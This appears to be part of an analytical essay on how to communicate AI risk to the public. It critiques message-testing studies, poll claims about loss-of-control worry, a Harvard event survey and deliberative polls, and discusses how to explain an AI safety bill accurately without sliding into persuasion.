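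The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas they might call every message excellent if they rated them one at a time. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking should be fairly precise.

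Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk did worst.

However, a ranking doesn't measure how well any of the messages work. People have to call some of the 18 messages the least compelling, whether they would sign a petition after reading any of them or would never sign one. A message scores zero if people choose it as best about as often as worst. Since every question makes people choose one of each, some messages must score below zero even if all of them would work. The test is good evidence that Americans find messages about jobs more compelling than messages about extinction, but not for the further conclusion of Trippenbach and colleagues that existential risk is "not an effective theme".

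There are other reasons to be cautious about the paper's conclusions. Its summary describes existential risk as the worst theme in every demographic group, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the whole mental health theme, which would otherwise have been zero, so a theme's score can depend heavily on how well a single three-sentence message is written. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about the threat to jobs but rarely connected it with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. That fits poorly with the idea that jobs are the best subject for a political campaign.

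The test recorded what people found compelling. It didn't directly measure what they knew about a safety measure, whether they supported one, or what they went on to do.

Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation and a third for Blue State, a campaign agency. The foundation describes its work as using media and data to "create urgency and encourage action" in the press release for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), its survey of more than 10,000 people. A finding that the public needs more relatable stories about AI suits organisations that produce such stories. But the authors also want governments to reduce catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail.

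Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for the result: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that nobody has shown directly that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. The first reason is the weakest. It comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend the beliefs they already have. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues reported that 21 laboratories had together failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic results.

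Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, reached a similar ranking by a stronger method. In its randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, reported in March 2026, people were most willing to act after reading about environmental damage from AI and least willing after reading about extinction, with job losses in between. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, the group also found that autonomous weapons were most likely to make people see AI as a threat. So the harm that alarms people most may not be the one they are most willing to act on. Social Change Lab warned in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages which succeed in an experiment might not mobilise anybody outside it.

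The rankings are awkward for anyone who wants to build support for the federal bills on frontier models. The most popular theme is jobs, which those bills would not protect. If a campaign used that theme, people might support a testing requirement because they expected it to save their jobs. Their support would rest on a misunderstanding, like that of the parent who thinks a pause would remove chatbots from schools.

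Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that anger over teenagers who died by suicide after talking to chatbots could lead to laws requiring tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which governments could later extend to catastrophic risks. This is plausible for audits and whistleblower protection, because an agency that learns to supervise companies for one purpose can use the experience for another. It is less convincing for the tests, because checking how a chatbot talks to a distressed teenager doesn't show whether it could help make a virus. Trippenbach and colleagues also concede that a campaign built on this anger might win only age limits and content warnings.

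### The case for talking about extinction

Someone can accept these rankings and still think that campaigners should talk plainly about extinction. If a campaigner wants to ban superintelligence because it might kill everyone, people need to know that to judge the ban. Otherwise the ban looks absurdly strict, as it would if the worst likely outcome were unemployment. People who join the campaign for another reason may also leave once a government deals with that concern.

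Critics often worry that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about catastrophe, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more regardless. This is strong evidence about worry, at least in the short term, but the experiments didn't test whether people understood a safety measure.

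Fear of death does not always make people stop listening. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success in raising concern. They say the danger did not seem abstract because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, the difficulty with AI is that people can't picture the disaster, and a better explanation might partly fix that.

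A message that fails as a slogan might still work as the start of a conversation. Many of the British parliamentarians whom ControlAI briefed on the risk of extinction from AI went on to support its campaign, but unlike people scrolling past a slogan, they could ask questions.

Campaigners with different concerns about AI can sometimes work together. In February 2026, about 300 people marched through London in what PauseAI UK calls the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harm AI already causes, and the two groups turned out in equal numbers. People who march together for different reasons may later find that they want different laws.

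### Did worry about losing control fall by half?

Some opponents of extinction messages claim that the warnings have already failed. They say that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and they attribute this finding to the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey.

The claimed fall over two years is poorly supported. The Seismic Foundation did not list it when announcing the survey's key findings. The survey's fieldwork took place in June 2025, so the earlier figure would have to come from another survey, and a different question or sample could produce most of the difference. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, cite the same survey and a 2023 British government survey as evidence that concern about losing control is "holding steady" at around 60%. The two accounts conflict unless they refer to different questions. The claim is not worth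 repeating without two figures from the same question.

More recent polls make such a collapse look unlikely, though none repeats the question. TechSpot (2026) reports that 52% of American adults told the Pew Research Center in June that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. RAi UK, a British research programme, surveyed 2,055 adults the same month and also concluded that people were becoming more cautious about AI. Rethink Priorities found that worry in the United States rose between 2023 and early 2025, although most people still worried only a little.

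These polls don't disprove the claim, because people could have become more worried about AI in general but less worried about losing control of it. Still, if general worry is rising, it is hard to argue that years of warnings have made the public complacent. It is equally hard to attribute the rise to the warnings, because people have also seen layoffs, deepfakes and the Hugging Face attack.

### The Harvard event

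On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's views changed. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

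Before and after, people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The median makes the change look larger than it was because people chose from seven ranges instead of giving a number. The middle person moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%", which Kestin and Soares recorded as 50% and 70%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Newcomers changed most:

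| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

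The audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement, and in 2024 only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. People who spend an evening hearing about a book with that title are probably more open to its argument than most. Those who answered both surveys may also differ from the rest of the audience, since they made up only about half of the roughly 180 people present. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have disliked the talk and left.

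There was also no control group. Kestin and Soares calculate that the results are 3,734 times more likely if the event tended to move people upwards than if they were equally likely to move either way. That practically rules out luck, but it doesn't show why people moved. They may have found the arguments convincing, picked up the mood of the room, or given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the social pressure, which anonymous answers would have reduced. Randomly choosing half of the audience to answer the second survey just before the talk, instead of after it, would have provided a control group.

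The effect also may not last. If hearing these arguments permanently raised people's estimates, those who had already heard a great deal should have started with higher estimates than newcomers, but the table shows that all the groups started at about the same level. This is weak evidence, because the groups are small and people chose for themselves how much to read about AI. A follow-up survey a month later would have been a better check.

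The survey at the event measured worry, how confident people were in their estimates, and how high a priority they gave the risk. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, but people can become more confident without becoming more accurate. The survey had no question about what should be done about the risk. Someone who left with an estimate of 70% might have wanted audits, a permanent ban or no action, and might have misunderstood any of these options.

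### What happens when people deliberate?

A deliberative poll gives people more time and more points of view than a talk or message, which usually presents one side's case. Organisers survey a random sample of people, send them a briefing checked by people on several sides of the issue, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts. They then repeat the survey, and often also survey a comparison group that did not take part. The Harvard study had no comparison group.

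Deliberation can change support for a policy a great deal. In America in One Room, a 2019 event run by Stanford University researchers and others, about 500 voters spent a long weekend discussing national issues. The share of Republicans who wanted the country to accept fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34%. But the participants read, listened, argued and met people unlike themselves, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from understanding the policies better. Few voters seem likely to spend a weekend discussing a detail of an AI bill, such as its audit clause.

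Deliberative events on AI have often focused more on how chatbots should behave than on laws for frontier models. In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on the principles chatbots should follow. People discussing whether a chatbot should pretend to be human have little reason to learn what a computing threshold is.

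Another exercise from that year shows how much depends on who writes the material. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes how 1,000 Americans judged statements about making AI safe for the public. They saw two statements at a time, chose the one they preferred, and could add their own. They read no briefing and did not discuss the statements, though six later took part in a round table with OpenAI, which had agreed to consider the results and respond.

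The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, but participants wrote all of the top five. The top statement was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, because relying too much on something they don't understand is a huge concern. The organisers would have missed what people cared about most if they had used only their own statements. They also removed statements they thought they could not act on, including one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. That made sense for a project about how to test language models, but supporters of a total ban could not vote for one.

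The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people want regulation, since statements calling for it ranked high and the one calling for no rules ranked last. The exercise measured priorities only once, so it can't show whether taking part changed anyone's understanding or support.

There are good reasons to hold such events even if they change few minds. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* warns of a public backlash if the people AI affects have no meaningful say in decisions about it. The questions participants ask the experts may be the most useful part for researchers studying misunderstanding, because they show what the briefing failed to explain.

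### How to explain a measure

None of these AI studies corrected a false belief about a specific safety measure and then tested whether support changed. The closest evidence comes from climate policy, where a five-minute video explaining a carbon tax raised support for the tax. Any advice on explaining an AI safety measure therefore has to draw on that research and on the mistakes people made about bills such as SB 1047.

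Here is how somebody might explain Anthropic's draft federal bill to a voter:

> This bill covers only companies that train very large AI models and either earn more ...

The explanation begins with who is covered because many people got this wrong about SB 1047 and pollsters on both sides left it out. After one sentence, a founder with ten employees knows they don't have to file reports. A threshold in dollars is also easier to understand than one in arithmetic operations.

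The second sentence sets out what companies must do, and the third sets out what they need not do. People might otherwise assume that a safety law works like drug approval, and a list of duties alone would not correct them. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020), a review by Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer, found little reliable evidence that corrections make people believe the false claim more, though some writers avoid mentioning false beliefs for fear of spreading them. It is still sensible to correct only mistakes that people actually make, because ruling out something nobody had mentioned, such as a presidential off switch, would puzzle readers.

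The explanation then states the costs. Leaving them out might win more support at first, but opponents will mention them later, and people may then wonder what else the explanation omitted. In a 1999 review of earlier experiments, Daniel O'Keefe found that messages which raised an objection and answered it were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that raised an objection without answering it were slightly less persuasive. The explanation above doesn't answer its objections because the answers would be forecasts. Nobody knows how long the tests would delay a model, so a writer who called the delay trivial would be arguing for the bill.

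If readers need to know about such forecasts, the writer can attribute them, as in "Supporters expect the tests to find dangerous abilities before release, but critics doubt the tests are good enough." This lets readers understand the bill without agreeing that it would work.

Finally, an opponent should check the text, much as Dean Ball helped to write the September poll on SB 1047. An opponent of Anthropic's draft might fairly object that "only companies" hides the effect on smaller firms, which could face new terms in their contracts with large developers. Half a sentence could fix that. But one opponent may not be enough, and it would be better to ask one critic who thinks the bill is too strict and one who thinks it is too weak. The first would hardly mind if the text left out which state laws readers would lose, but the second would want it included.

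The writer doesn't have to accept every change a critic requests. If a critic wants the text to say that the bill would destroy American AI, the writer can reply that this is a forecast and offer to attribute it. It is more useful to ask critics whether anything in the text is false or would lead readers to expect something the bill doesn't do. The writer should also date the explanation, because legislators may amend the bill. An explanation of SB 1047's shutdown requirement that was accurate in April 2024 was wrong by June.

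All this makes an explanation longer, so fewer people will read it. The example above is about 100 words, too long for a headline or many poll questions. A shorter version should probably include who the bill covers and the main duty it imposes. It would leave out the costs, so a pollster who used it should report the result as support for the bill's goals.

### When explanation becomes persuasion

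An accurate text can still be designed to persuade. Suppose a campaign tests the explanation above, finds that the sentence about state laws lowers support, and deletes it. The remaining text is true, but the campaign has chosen its facts to raise support. More readers would favor the bill even though they would understand it less well.

In *Transparent Communication of Evidence Does Not Undermine Public Trust in Evidence* (2022), John Kerr and colleagues had British participants read either a persuasive text or a balanced one, which gave risks as well as benefits and admitted uncertainty. In the experiment on nuclear power, people found the balanced text more trustworthy, but those who read the persuasive text supported nuclear power more. In the experiment on Covid-19 vaccines, people trusted both texts equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated whichever one they read. People who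 started out neutral or sceptical trusted the balanced text more in both experiments.

A campaigner for AI audits could therefore have to choose between a one-sided message, which might win more support in the short term, and a balanced one, which might earn more trust from people who doubt the idea. Kerr and colleagues did not follow their participants through a campaign, so it isn't clear which effect would matter more by the time of a vote.

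Persuasion is not wrong in itself. When Soares went to Harvard to argue that AI could kill everyone, he was open about his position, which was already clear from the title of his book. Persuasion becomes a problem when someone presents an argument as a neutral explanation, or counts the people it persuades as informed supporters. Government agencies and pollsters have a stronger duty to be balanced than campaigners do, because people expect them not to take sides.

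Choosing which harm to talk about is harder to judge. A campaigner can honestly tell parents about the danger chatbots pose to teenagers and ask them to support a law addressing it. If the campaigner then asks the same parents to support a bill on biological weapons and lets them assume it would protect their children from chatbots, each statement may be true while the overall impression is false. The campaigner could prevent this by adding, "This bill would not change how chatbots talk to children." Some parents would probably lose interest, and the campaign would find out how many of its supporters wanted the bill it was proposing.
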